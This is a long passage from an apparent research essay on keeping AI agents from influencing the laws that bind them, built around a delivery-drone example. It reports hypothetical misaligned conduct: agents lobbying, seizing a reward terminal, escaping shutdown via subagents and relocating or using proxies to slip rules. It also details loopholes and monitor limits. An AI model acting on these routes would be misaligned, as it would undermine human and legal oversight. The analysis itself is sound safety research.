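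Both works respond with a *stepwise* baseline. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing from now on, instead of with having done nothing since the beginning. For the drone, this would mean obeying today's law, whatever caused it, and forecasting how the law would develop if the drone did nothing from now on. The drone expects 10 without a campaign against the provoked ban and 9 with one, so it doesn't campaign. If the ban comes, the drone complies and starts its next forecast from a world with the ban.

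This is much better than a single, permanent baseline, but it works only if the drone ignores the fact that its baseline will move. If it foresees having to obey the ban later, it expects 7 without a campaign and 8.4 with one, so it again has a motive to campaign, as the foresighted drone did under current-objective planning. A drone that ignores the moving baseline doesn't buy the quieter rotors or prepare for a ban that its own noise makes likely. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) warn in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that removing an agent's incentive to influence something is safe only if that thing is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. A council that legislates in response to noise isn't stable in this sense, because the drone can easily affect it by accident.

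### Estimating a law that never existed

For the concert robot, the counterfactual depends on a single fact about each visitor, which an ID check can reveal, but the drone has to predict votes that never took place. According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, an agent can learn to make such predictions if the process that updates its reward function is stable, can be learned from data, and works the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Legislatures meet these conditions poorly because a council votes on drones only a few times, its members change, and each vote affects the next. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by giving the agent a perfect model of its small simulated world.

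Nobody can check the estimate afterwards either, because nobody will ever observe what the council would have done without the drone. Carroll and colleagues also define influence by comparing the world with one in which the system does nothing. They admit that it is hard to say in practice what doing nothing means, and they recommend extra caution where this is especially hard.

The choice of estimator therefore matters a great deal. Raising the estimated probability of counterfactual repeal from 0.1 to 0.6 raises the drone's expected reward from 4.6 to 7.6, so the company has a reason to prefer a lenient estimator. If the drone's behaviour can affect the estimate, the drone has a reason to lobby the estimator instead of the council. Using a language model as the estimator would not make the estimate independent. Kolt worries that agents built on the same few models could create a "legal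 monoculture", in which they share the same biased sample of legal values and make correlated mistakes. Drones that shared an estimator would all break the same laws at the same time.

The best available arrangement is probably for a public agency to publish an official estimate of the counterfactual law. But the agency would then decide which limits apply to the drone, based on votes that nobody cast. Much of the case for tying an agent to the law is that elected representatives pass it and courts review it, and neither is true of the counterfactual law.

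Armstrong, Leike and colleagues reach a related conclusion about learning processes in general. If humans can modify a process while it is running, the agent can almost certainly rig it, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance. But designers tie the drone's constraint to the law so that a legislature can change the constraint while the drone is running, by amending the law.

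### Going to court to find out

Claim 5 still leaves the agent with a reason to learn what the law is. Suppose a statute on low flight is ambiguous, and the courts are equally likely to read it either way. As before, the drone subtracts 20 for low flight if the law forbids it. Without a ruling, flying low is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 20) = 0 on average, so the drone detours and earns 4. If it brings a test case, it loses 1 but learns how judges read the statute. It can then fly low if the statute allows it and detour otherwise, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 6 on average. The drone would give up to 3 to get the ruling.

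As with the council vote in the depot example, the drone is indifferent to which side wins. It would rather face a well-prepared landowner than a poorly prepared one, because a ruling based on a one-sided argument is weaker evidence of how courts would normally read the statute. It might offer to pay the landowner's lawyers. But the landowner still has to spend a year in court, and the ruling applies to everybody. The designer also has to define the counterfactual law carefully, because nobody sues under the default policy and the definition must still cover how courts would have ruled if someone had.

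An agent that can influence its own standard may instead have an interest in not finding out what that standard is. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues simulated an agent that is supposed to ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The ordinary agent is undecided until it first asks a parent, and it then adopts the career that parent recommends. When both parents would have said "doctor", it learned not to ask, remained undecided and took the money. This earned 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the correct standard. The counterfactual agent was judged by what the mother would have said if asked. It went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

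When the mother would have said "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent walked over to the mother to get the answer it wanted, though it already knew what she would say. It earned 9.5, and the counterfactual agent, which skipped the visit, earned 9.9. Both kinds of behaviour have close legal equivalents. A drone bound only by the laws it has looked up would benefit from not searching thoroughly, and one that needs an actual ruling would sue even if it could predict the result. Holding the agent to the counterfactual law removes both motives.

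### Looking for the law that lawmakers intended

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe another uninfluenceable design, called *direct learning*, in which the agent tries to satisfy the reward function its user intended. That function is hidden from the agent, so it treats what the user says and does as evidence. The agent cannot change what the user intended, so tampering with the evidence would only mislead the agent itself. Under assumptions like those for Claim 5, its only possible reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative.

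In a legal version, the drone would obey an *intended law*, which it infers from statutes, debates and court decisions. It would give little weight to a repeal that its own campaign had produced, because such a repeal is weak evidence of what lawmakers really wanted. To weigh evidence this way, the drone needs to know how likely each piece of evidence would be under each possible intention. The designer has to supply these probabilities because, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues stress, the agent never observes the intended reward function and so cannot learn them from experience.

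A small calculation shows how much depends on them. Suppose the drone initially gives a probability of 0.1 to the idea that lawmakers intend to allow low flight. If they do, they repeal the rule with probability 0.9. If they don't, they repeal it by mistake with probability 0.05, but a campaign raises this to 0.5. After a repeal, the drone's estimate should be:

- if nobody campaigned, 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) ≈ 0.67
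- if the drone campaigned, 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45) ≈ 0.17

If the designer forgets that campaigns affect votes, the drone will use 0.67 in both cases. A campaign then raises the probability of such favourable evidence from 0.135 to 0.54, so the drone again has a reason to campaign.

Even with correct probabilities, an agent might disregard a binding statute because it is poor evidence of what lawmakers wanted. If a rival's lobbyists had pushed through a ban on low flight, a drone that followed the intended law might conclude that the ban was a mistake and ignore it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that a direct-learning agent doesn't learn from an update that it judges uninformative, which is harmless only if its judgment is right. Few people would want a drone to decide which statutes reflect what lawmakers wanted. Inferring intentions is more useful for interpreting an ambiguous statute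 than for setting a clear one aside. Kolt and colleagues suggest adapting the rules that courts use for interpretation, so that agents respect both the letter and the spirit of the law.

As a safeguard, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose letting people replace the agent's learning process. The agent would plan as if no replacement were coming, so it would have no reason to resist one. If the drone's estimates of the intended or counterfactual law were wrong, its operators could switch it back to following the law in force.

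### Counting only decisions that the drone cannot affect

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise that the policy counterfactual gives people no actual control over the agent. Removing a visitor's wristband would not stop the robot from serving that visitor if it believed the visitor was old enough. They therefore propose a *causal counterfactual*, under which the agent obeys the actual event once it is settled but plans only for cases in which it could not have influenced that event.

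For the robot, these are the 1% of cases in which a human checks the visitor's ID. When the robot decides whether to give a wristband, its drinks reward counts only in those cases. The human will correct any mistake, so extra wristbands bring no extra sales. At the bar, the robot looks at the visitor's wrist. It can't rule out that a human checked this visitor, and if one did, the wristband is correct.

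This suits the law better than the policy counterfactual, because a ban would bind the drone once the council passed it, whatever had provoked it. To reproduce the 1%, a town could occasionally let a panel of citizens that no campaign could reach decide on the low-flight rule in place of the council. The drone would plan only for the panel's decisions. If the panel would repeal the rule with probability 0.1, the drone would value not campaigning at 4.6 and campaigning at 3.6, so it would not campaign.

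However, the drone must never be certain that the council made the decision. If it were, none of the cases it considered possible would count, and every action would score the same, including unlawful flights. The robot is naturally uncertain because it learns of a human check only when it has made a mistake. But councils vote in public, so the town would have to hide which body had made each law. Few people would accept that in a democracy. The panel's decision would also have to be independent of the drone's noise, since the drone could otherwise influence it just by flying. But a panel that had never heard the drone could hardly judge whether the town needed a ban.

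## Can the agent be trained to ignore benefits that come through the law?

The citizens' panel gave the drone decisions that it could plan for but not influence. A simulator can also provide such decisions, without any town having to hide which body made a law. The designer could train the drone in a simulated town where a lottery decides every change in the law, so that campaigning never benefits the drone. The trained drone would then work in a real town and obey that town's laws.

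Farquhar and colleagues describe exactly what this kind of training achieves. They don't discuss legislation as a target, but their *path-specific objectives* apply to it fairly well.

### Delicate parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the world into a robust part and a *delicate* part. The delicate part is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are an example. Nobody wants to write down which beliefs a recommendation system should encourage, so the designer removes the system's incentive to influence them.

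The law variable, L, fits both halves of the definition, because lobbying can do harm and a drone company is badly placed to write a reward function that ranks statutes. Farquhar and colleagues add that a designer may leave something out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. The drone would likewise apply the low-flight rule and let the council decide whether the rule is a good one.

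A path-specific objective compares an action a with a default action ā. The consequences of choosing a spread only along the arrows that the designer has kept, and the delicate state develops as if the agent had chosen ā. For each action, the agent therefore calculates the expected value of

U(a, π, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward, π is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards, and Z_ā is the course that the delicate state would take after the default action. For the drone, Z is L, and the default might be to fly the usual deliveries and say nothing to the council.

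To get this objective, Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrows to the delicate state from both the agent's actions and the rest of the world. The second deletion is important for legislation because much of the drone's influence reaches the council through residents who have heard it fly past. Together, the deletions remove every route from the drone to L, which a ban on lobbying could not do. No chain then leads from the drone's decision through L to its reward, so by the graphical test, the drone has no instrumental control incentive over L.

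The arrows out of L stay in place, so the law in the model still determines where the drone may fly, which rivals may operate and who owns the land. The proof therefore doesn't need the privacy assumption that was a problem for current-objective planning.

### Training the drone on a lottery

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, write the training procedure as an algorithm. Applied to the drone, it has three steps:

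1. Draw the causal influence diagram and delete every arrow into L that starts from the drone's decisions or from anything they affect.
2. Decide how the other parties behave, and give L a *natural distribution*, which says how likely each change in the law is without the deleted arrows.
3. Train the drone in the altered model.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get the natural distribution, which serves as the lottery. The most principled is to simulate what would happen from now on under a trustworthy default policy. If that is too hard, the designer can estimate how the delicate state usually develops, for example from the rate at which councils in other towns have repealed similar rules. The crudest option is to hold the delicate state at its present value, which for the drone amounts to short-sighted planning with the law held fixed for everybody. Whichever method the designer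 picks, the drone's action must not affect the result, even indirectly.

Suppose the lottery repeals the low-flight rule with probability 0.1 and passes the licensing rule that shuts out the rival with probability 0.1. The expected benefit of the licensing rule is then 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 with or without a campaign, so the 1 spent on a campaign is wasted. The table compares this case with the earlier examples, using the same invented figures. In the last two rows, a ban on low flight is 90% likely, and the kit is the larger battery that makes detours more profitable.

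| Choice | Ordinary drone | Drone trained on the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing rule, no campaign | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Licensing rule, campaign | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Repeal, no campaign | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Repeal, campaign | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Likely ban, no kit | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Likely ban, kit | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The trained drone never campaigns and, unlike the compensated and short-sighted drones, it buys the kit. It also has no motive to defend or provoke a rule that hampers its rivals.

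The campaign for the licensing rule could still benefit the agent if the rival reacted to it before any vote, as under short-sighted planning. Here the designer can prevent this by making the simulated rival base its expectations on the lottery's odds.

The design of the simulator also affects what the drone learns from the law. In the depot example, a council vote revealed whether residents tolerated drones. If the simulator draws the vote independently of the residents' attitude, the drone will learn that votes reveal nothing about it and will ignore a useful signal once deployed. The simulator should first draw the residents' attitude and then let that attitude determine the vote.

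### Obeying a law that the lottery did not choose

Once deployed in the real town, the drone reads the current law from a legal database and detours wherever that law forbids low flight, as it learned to do in the simulator. If a ban is passed or repealed, the drone follows the new law, whatever caused the change. It obeys even a ban it provoked, which the drone that followed the counterfactual law would have ignored.

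Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 but a person is standing on it, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, even because the agent pushed them by accident, the agent takes the short path.

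The drone could likewise profit from a repeal it had helped to cause, but it doesn't count that profit when it decides what to do. It earns less than it could have by campaigning, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that a low score isn't a mistake when the reward function leaves out part of what people care about.

The simulator has to include a wide range of laws for this to work. A drone trained only on the low-flight rule and its repeal might respond badly to a night curfew or a weight limit. The designer can include many unlikely laws in training, as long as the drone's forecasts still give them realistic probabilities.

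### Learning from one world and planning in another

A drone that keeps learning after launch could soon undo its training. It would learn that votes tend to go its way after a campaign, and an algorithm that rewarded it for its actual earnings would train it to campaign. The designer could stop all learning at launch, but then the drone would also stop learning about weather and customers.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a solution that uses two diagrams, where most researchers draw one. In the *learning world*, the agent records what happens and builds the most accurate predictive model it can. The *planning world* is that model after the designer has edited it. At every step, the agent finds the best action in the edited model and then performs it in the real world. The drone could therefore know that campaigns change votes, since the arrow from campaigns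 to L would be missing only from the model it uses to plan.

Holtman starts with an accurate model, finds every path from the agent's decisions to its reward that passes through whatever the agent should have no incentive to influence, and deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path remains. His main example is an agent that makes paperclips and receives its reward function through an input terminal. It can make 10 paperclips, or it can upload a function that always gives a reward of 10^10000. An agent that plans with the accurate model uploads the function, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman reroutes the arrows in the model the agent plans with, so that all future rewards depend on the function in force today. Uploading a new function then brings no reward, and the agent makes paperclips.

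Where the designer cuts the path matters when the agent is constrained by a law. Holtman's agent cuts it after the terminal, so future changes no longer affect its planned rewards. Farquhar and colleagues cut it before the delicate state, so future changes still count, but the agent plans as if it could not cause them. The recipe allows either cut, but only the second gives the drone a reason to buy the compliance kit.

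Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes an earlier agent that behaves exactly like the one with the terminal, and he calls its failure to prepare *bureaucratic blindness*. He doesn't think it is always a defect. A well-run agency keeps granting solar-panel subsidies until the policy changes, even if its staff know that the subsidies have failed. A project team that is allowed to ignore the risk of cancellation will not spend its budget lobbying senior management to keep the project alive. This blindness helps keep management in control, but it suits a single decision about a subsidy better than a five-year delivery contract.

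Cutting after L causes a second problem, because an accurate model of the people in the planning world will include their reactions. If the simulated drone keeps flying low after a ban, the simulated police may seize it, which gives it a reason to delay the ban. Holtman found a similar effect in a simulation, where an agent lobbied at some intermediate levels of lobbying power because people in its imagined future attacked the factory that ignored their instructions. Cutting before L avoids this conflict, because the simulated drone obeys whatever law the lottery produces and the simulated police live under the same law.

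### Gains that run alongside the law

Removing the path through L leaves every other path in place, and some of them are hard to distinguish from lobbying. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, illustrate this objection with an algorithm that matches players in a mobile game. It pairs a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive sword. The player loses, concludes that the sword decided the match, and buys one. A designer could remove the incentive to manipulate the player's opinion of the swords by scoring the algorithm on what the player would buy with their original opinion. But the match also teaches the player about the game, which still leads to purchases. Armstrong and Gorman argue that if the player's knowledge and opinions are statistically linked, the algorithm can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the opinions.

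Similarly, suppose the drone can run an advertisement about absurd flight rules that costs 1, brings in orders worth 1.2, and raises the probability of repeal from 0.1 to 0.6. The trained drone gives no weight to the repeal, but it still runs the advertisement for the net gain of 0.2, so an observer could not distinguish it from a lobbyist.

Armstrong and Gorman were criticising a recommendation design by Carey and colleagues, one of whom agreed that an agent with no control incentive over something can still influence it. The group had added the word "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Holtman, commenting on the same post, prefers to say that such designs *suppress* an incentive. That seems right for the drone. If an advertisement about fast delivery also cost 1 and brought in orders worth 1.3, the trained drone would choose it, while the ordinary drone would choose the advertisement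 that changes the law. The design is an improvement because it stops the drone from choosing actions for their effect on the council, but some profitable actions will still affect the council.

The designer could also treat public opinion about drones as delicate. The drone would then treat all advertising as a waste of money. Holtman points out that each further cut makes the agent worse at its job, and that anyone who wanted to keep cutting could more easily use a random number generator to choose the agent's actions.

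### Changing the law by accident

The trained drone also does nothing to avoid an accidental change in the law. In the earlier example, the drone's noise provoked a ban half the time, and quieter rotors costing 1 made the ban unlikely. The designer uses the drone's usual flights as the default policy, so the lottery passes the ban half the time. In the drone's planning model the rotors have no effect on the council, so it expects 7 without them and 6 with them. It therefore doesn't buy them, although the company could have expected 8.4 with them. The drone can still predict the ban, and may buy a kit to prepare for it.

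These accidents may not cancel out. If noisy routes are the profitable ones, a whole fleet will choose them and push the council in the same direction. Farquhar and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated recommendation system, where users' tastes drifted even when the system chose at random. They point out that earlier designs of this kind also depend on stability, which nobody had acknowledged. Nobody has a general way to prove that something is stable, though one bad example can show that it isn't.

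They consider stability more plausible in systems that already withstand pressure from many competing sides. A national legislature with organised lobbies on both sides of most questions may qualify, but a small council that has heard from one drone company and forty angry residents probably doesn't.

The designer can reduce the harm by penalizing noise in the reward. A penalty of 2 for flying with loud rotors would leave the drone with a reward of 5 if it kept them and 6 if it replaced them, so it would replace them. The penalty should depend on measured noise, because if it depended on the number of complaints, the drone would gain by making the complaints form hard to find.

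Sahbane and colleagues note that an agent trained this way will not deceive the person it is cut off from, but it will not teach or persuade that person either. If the drone discovers that its flights are dangerous in fog, it has no reason to tell the council, even if doing so would lead to a better rule. The researchers propose a more selective method called *shielding*. A monitor checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps a known safe policy in place until it finds a better one that passes. A shield could let the drone testify honestly while stopping it from misleading the council. But somebody must define improper influence precisely enough for a program to detect it, and the researchers' monitor has to test every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

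### A false forecast, and someone to supply it

The drone plans with a false model of its own effects, which can cost money even when it behaves well. Suppose the company itself orders a campaign that raises the probability of repeal to 0.6, while the probability in the lottery remains 0.1. Special batteries for detours cost 2 and are worth 3 if the rule stays in force. The drone uses the lottery's probability to calculate an expected net value of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so it buys them. Their actual expected net value is 0.4 × 3 − 2 = −0.8. A forecaster could add the ordered campaign to the lottery, provided the drone had no part in the decision to order it.

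Someone has to supply the lottery's probabilities, just as someone had to estimate the counterfactual law, but a bad estimate does much less damage here. An agent that obeys the counterfactual law will break the actual law if the estimate is too lenient. The trained drone uses the estimate only for planning, and it keeps detouring for as long as the real rule stands. The company therefore has an ordinary commercial reason to want an accurate estimate. Even if the estimate is inaccurate, the drone has no incentive to influence L, as long as it cannot affect the estimate.

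The forecast is also easier to make than an estimate of what the law would be if there were no drone, because the default, in which the drone flies as usual and doesn't contact the council, is close to what happens on most days.

Experiments in the real town could not measure the objective itself, however. According to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. The objective must treat a flight at six in the morning as having happened when the customer receives the parcel, and as not having happened when the council votes. A real trial cannot produce both conditions. A simulator can, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator. Farquhar and colleagues also note that it is difficult to draw a correct diagram of a real setting and to observe everything the method needs.

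### When the task itself runs through the law

Sahbane and colleagues built a small game that shows how a designer can remove too many of an agent's paths to reward. One player sees a number and sends a signal to the other, who then bets on the number. The first player can earn reward only by influencing the second player's bet. If the designer removes that path, every policy scores the same, so the first player learns nothing.

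Much of the drone's legitimate business works this way. Suppose it can buy a right of way across a field for 1 and save detours worth 3. If the designer has made all ownership part of the delicate state, the lottery decides who holds the right of way, so the purchase appears to achieve nothing and the drone never makes it. The designer must therefore treat sales and contracts as robust and statutes about property as delicate. The drone would then buy the right of way but would not campaign for the statute that turns railway strips into public land.

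Court judgments are harder to divide. If a customer owes the drone 5 and a lawsuit that costs 1 has an 80% chance of recovering it, suing has an expected gain of 3. But if the drone's lottery decided every court case, the drone would not sue. The designer can instead count a judgment's effect on the parties and leave only its effect on later cases to the lottery, which works well for an unpaid bill.

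This approach works less well for a test case about low flight over one landowner's field, where the benefit to the parties is permission to fly there. If a lawsuit costs 1 and raises the chance of permission by 0.5, the drone will still sue over any field where permission is worth more than 2 to it, and each victory will also change the law for every other field.

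## Which ways round remain under all four designs?

The drone that sues over one field at a time gets round the lottery because the designer counted each judgment's effect on the parties as a private matter. The other designs also depend on what the designer counts as law. That decision determines which changes call for compensation, what a drone that plans by today's law holds fixed, and what the counterfactual law covers. The drone may gain by changing anything the designer leaves out of L. Even a complete L doesn't stop the drone from going where other rules apply, handing work to software that lacks its safeguards, or lobbying when ordered to.

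### A letter that leaves the statute alone

Suppose L covers statutes and court rulings, and the low-flight statute is certain to stay in force. The city's aviation office can still write a letter saying it won't enforce the statute against delivery drones. The designer has told the drone to treat such letters as permission, so that an unenforced rule doesn't hold back only the most obedient drones. Using the same invented figures as for repeal, the letter arrives with probability 0.1 if the drone does nothing and 0.6 if it gives up 1 unit of reward to ask for it. Asking therefore raises the drone's expected reward from 4.6 to 6.6, just as campaigning for repeal did.

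None of the four designs stops the drone from influencing the letter. The compensated drone loses nothing, because no statute has changed. The drone that plans by today's law treats the letter as a fact, like a landowner's consent, rather than a change in the law. Using a counterfactual statute makes no difference, because it is the same as the real one. The lottery decides only statutes and rulings, so the drone can still influence letters.

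Kolt uses the old distinction between "law in books", the text of the rules, and "law in action", what officials do with them. He expects AI agents to reshape both, and expects that they may eventually decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. When the drone writes to an office, another agent might then draft the reply.

Agents that work for a government could lose a constraint with even less notice. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the US president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch, and usually delegates this power to the attorney general, who delegates it to an office in the Department of Justice. Many of the rules that bind the executive are unlikely to reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law-following agent could refuse to follow such an interpretation. If it could not refuse, an internal memo might free it from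 a rule without a vote or lawsuit.

The designer could make the drone ignore letters and obey every statute as written. But O'Keefe and colleagues don't ask agents to obey every law, because refraining from murder matters far more than refraining from jaywalking. Somebody then has to keep a list of the laws the drone must obey. Taking the low-flight rule off that list is worth the same 6 to the drone as repealing it, so the list belongs in L too.

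A drone that ignores letters also still has an interest in enforcement. Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that liability, asset seizure and damage to reputation change what any competent agent stands to gain or lose, even if its developers trained it to give legal commands no weight of their own. If the designer lets the drone take some legal risk over land of doubtful ownership, it will still have a reason to seek a letter that ends the fines there, just as fines gave the drone under the counterfactual law a reason to lobby.

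The alternative is to widen L to cover other ways the drone could get the same freedom. The aviation office could agree in a settlement that "low" means below 20 metres, an industry committee could revise a technical standard cited in the statute, or a clerk could change an entry in the land register from private to public. But if L covered all of these, the drone could no longer see any benefit in applying for an ordinary permit or reporting a mistake in the register.

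One workable rule is to treat an official act as law if it applies to a whole class of flights, and as a fact if it decides one application by published criteria. Under this rule, the letter about delivery drones counts as law and a permit for one route counts as a fact. The rule works less well where a single company does most of the flying, because giving that company a hundred route permits has nearly the same effect as repealing the law. The designer would have to monitor the total number of permits as well as each one.

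### Moving to a different set of rules

An agent's duties depend on the law and on the agent's own circumstances. One can write them as

duties = L(place, legal form, activity)

All four designs deal with changes in the function L, but the drone can change the input to L instead. Suppose the county across the river allows low flight. Moving the depot there costs 2, and the longer trips reduce the value of the drone's work from 10 to 8, which leaves 6. The drone expects only 4 or 4.6 if it stays, so it moves under every design.

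It is hard to call this an abuse, because every detour round private land is already a choice about which rules apply, and the residents near the old depot get the quiet that the rule was meant to give them. Changing the legal form is more troubling. If the rule covers only unsupervised flights, the company could pay somebody 1 to press a button before each take-off. The drone's work would then be worth 9, and it would still fly low over the same bedrooms.

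*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) classifies such manoeuvres under the European Union's AI Act and calls them "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. It cites the legal scholar Wachter's suggestion that firms might add a "token" human to an AI system to avoid liability under a separate EU proposal. Lawmakers can close some of these gaps themselves. On one reading, some provisions of the AI Act exist to stop developers from escaping it by relocating themselves or their systems.

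Relocation is harder to control for software than for drones. A drone is always above a particular piece of land, but a travel-booking program could move to a server in another country within minutes. In the discussion under O'Keefe's essay *Law-Following AI 3* (2022), a reader asked whose law an AI should follow. O'Keefe replied that policymakers would have to settle questions of jurisdiction and choice of law, that they were not close to doing so, and that regulatory arbitrage was a risk. That left a large gap in the proposal, since "obey the law in force" is incomplete without a rule for deciding which jurisdiction's law applies.

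A designer could tie the constraint to the place where people feel the effects. That works for noise, and it stops an agent from avoiding a rule by using a server in another country. For changes of legal form, the designer could ask whether the people the rule protects are as well off as if it still applied. Moving the depot across the river passes this test, but having an employee press a button does not. Kolt hopes for something similar from agents that regard themselves as bound by the law and so respect its spirit. He calls building such agents a tall order, because agents tend to game whatever test researchers use to check. He also repeats security researcher Bruce Schneier's warning that an AI told to maximise profit legally would probably find many new loopholes, some beyond human comprehension. Noise at a bedroom window can be measured, but the parties to a tax dispute often disagree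 about the purpose of the rule.

Companies can also choose among courts. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change the interpretation of the law for all law-following agents at once. They suggest that such disputes first go to panels of district judges drawn at random from around the country. They want to avoid concentrating power, but random panels would also stop the drone's company from filing its test case before the most sympathetic judge.

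### An assistant without the safeguards

Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to build only agents that also shut down on command. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a simple form of utility indifference doesn't achieve this. Carey studied games in which a human recommends actions to an AI system that is uncertain about what the human values. The system can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one game in ten, a sign error in the system's reward function makes the −50 look like +54. The faulty system then takes the risky path whatever the human recommends. The human receives −50 in 5% of all games, which makes the human's expected reward negative.

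Hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown command raises the human's expected reward to 0.9, as long as the system cannot avoid the state in which the command works. If it can avoid that state, the losses return. Carey therefore compensates the system for shutting down with the reward it would otherwise have expected from that point on. This leaves the system almost indifferent between accepting shutdown and avoiding the state. A slight loss from avoiding the state is enough to make it accept shutdown, but it will still avoid the state if doing so earns slightly more, perhaps because it can put the button's hardware to another use.

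Carey points out that the detour could equally represent the system removing its own ability to shut down, so this form of indifference also fails to make a system preserve its shutdown behaviour in *subagents*, the programs it creates to act for it. He leaves the problem unsolved. He considers making the indifference exact, but then the system's choice is often undefined. If the human broke every tie, the human would decide whenever shutdown is possible, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous system.

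The result concerns one simple formula and a shutdown button, but something similar can happen with the law. Suppose the drone needs a route-planning assistant. One version has the same safeguards against lobbying as the drone. An ordinary version is cheaper by 0.1 and earns a commission on every delivery, so it has its own reason to write to the council. Its lobbying raises the probability of repeal from 0.1 to 0.6, at no charge to the drone.

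| Design of the drone | Hires the safeguarded assistant | Hires the ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 3.9 | 4 |
| Today's law, short-sighted | 3.9 | 4 |
| Counterfactual law | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Trained on the lottery | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The drone hires the ordinary assistant under every design because doing so saves 0.1 and the drone gives no weight to the assistant's effect on the law. It isn't trying to acquire a lobbyist, and it would hire the other assistant if that one were cheaper.

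*Law-Following AI 3* describes a more deliberate use of a subagent. Two AI developers agree to share their profits, but one firm's agent creates a subagent that secretly earns money and posts cheques straight to the firm's shareholders. The money never passes through the firm, so the other developer can hardly reach it. A compensated drone could evade its correction in a similar way if the designer charged only the company's own accounts. O'Keefe proposes a contract that covers every sufficiently advanced agent a firm trains, uses, benefits from or deploys, with a neutral inspector to check them. "Benefits from" matters here because the drone's company may neither own nor operate the assistant that lobbies for it.

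Such a contract requires people to know which agent acts for whom. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a verified ID showing it follows the law. Hadfield and Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that the infrastructure for identifying and registering AI agents doesn't yet exist.

### A hundred comments, none of them decisive

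Suppose the company runs 100 drones, each with its own copy of the agent. The council holds a consultation and will relax the low-flight rule if it receives at least 60 submissions in favor. Nobody else sends one. Each submission costs 0.01 and brings publicity worth 0.03, so under any of the four designs, every copy sends one to gain the net 0.02. The council receives 100 submissions and relaxes the rule.

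If any one copy had stayed silent, the council would have received 99 submissions instead of 100 and made the same decision. An auditor who examines the copies one at a time will therefore correctly find that each copy's submission made no difference to the law, even though the rule would have stayed in place without the fleet.

In this version the copies change the law as a side effect, but they can also acquire a joint motive to change it. Suppose the publicity disappears, so a copy only loses 0.01 by making a submission. To work out the counterfactual law for a copy, the designer removes that copy from the town and leaves the other 99. Their submissions still get the rule relaxed, so the copy may fly low. No single copy gains by writing, but all of them run the same policy. Training that policy on the fleet's results would favor writing, which earns each copy 9.99, over silence, which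 earns 4. The lottery fails in the same way if the simulator cuts only one copy's influence and treats the rest as part of the town.

Compensation does better here. It subtracts 6 from each copy's reward when the council relaxes the rule, whoever caused the change, so each copy ends up with 3.99 if it writes and 4 if it stays silent. A fleet that plans by today's law and ignores later changes gets the same two figures. Treating the whole fleet as a single agent fixes the other two designs. The default policy then silences all 100 copies, so the rule stays in the counterfactual law, and the simulator cuts the arrows from every copy to the council.

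The boundary of the fleet is less clear. If a rival's drones run on the same base model, they might write to the council for the same reasons, without any contact between the companies. Kolt warns that billions of agents may make rapid small decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together. If the designer counts all drones on the same model as one agent, the counterfactual law becomes the law of a town with none of those drones, which is much harder to estimate.

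Real consultations are rarely so mechanical. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) point out that US law doesn't require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and puts more weight on the substance of each distinct argument. The public still sees the number, however. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the government's consultation website could claim to represent up to 999,999 people. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026), Marcum and Haddad describe testing this on one proposal, where the displayed count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a separate proposal about federal grants, when there were just over 164,000.

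A single agent could have used that loophole without any copies. The website has since removed the question, so an agent that wants a large count now needs many submissions. Copies could also each raise a different technical objection. An agency that has to justify its final rule in detail would then need much longer to finish a strict rule, even if no single objection would have delayed it.

### When the company asks for a campaign

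None of the four designs makes an agent refuse to lobby. Suppose the company asks the drone's agent to write a submission against the low-flight rule and gives it a reward of 2 if the company's lawyer approves the text. Writing it carries a penalty of 1. The agent writes it for a net gain of 1, because the reward depends on the lawyer's approval and not on the council's vote.

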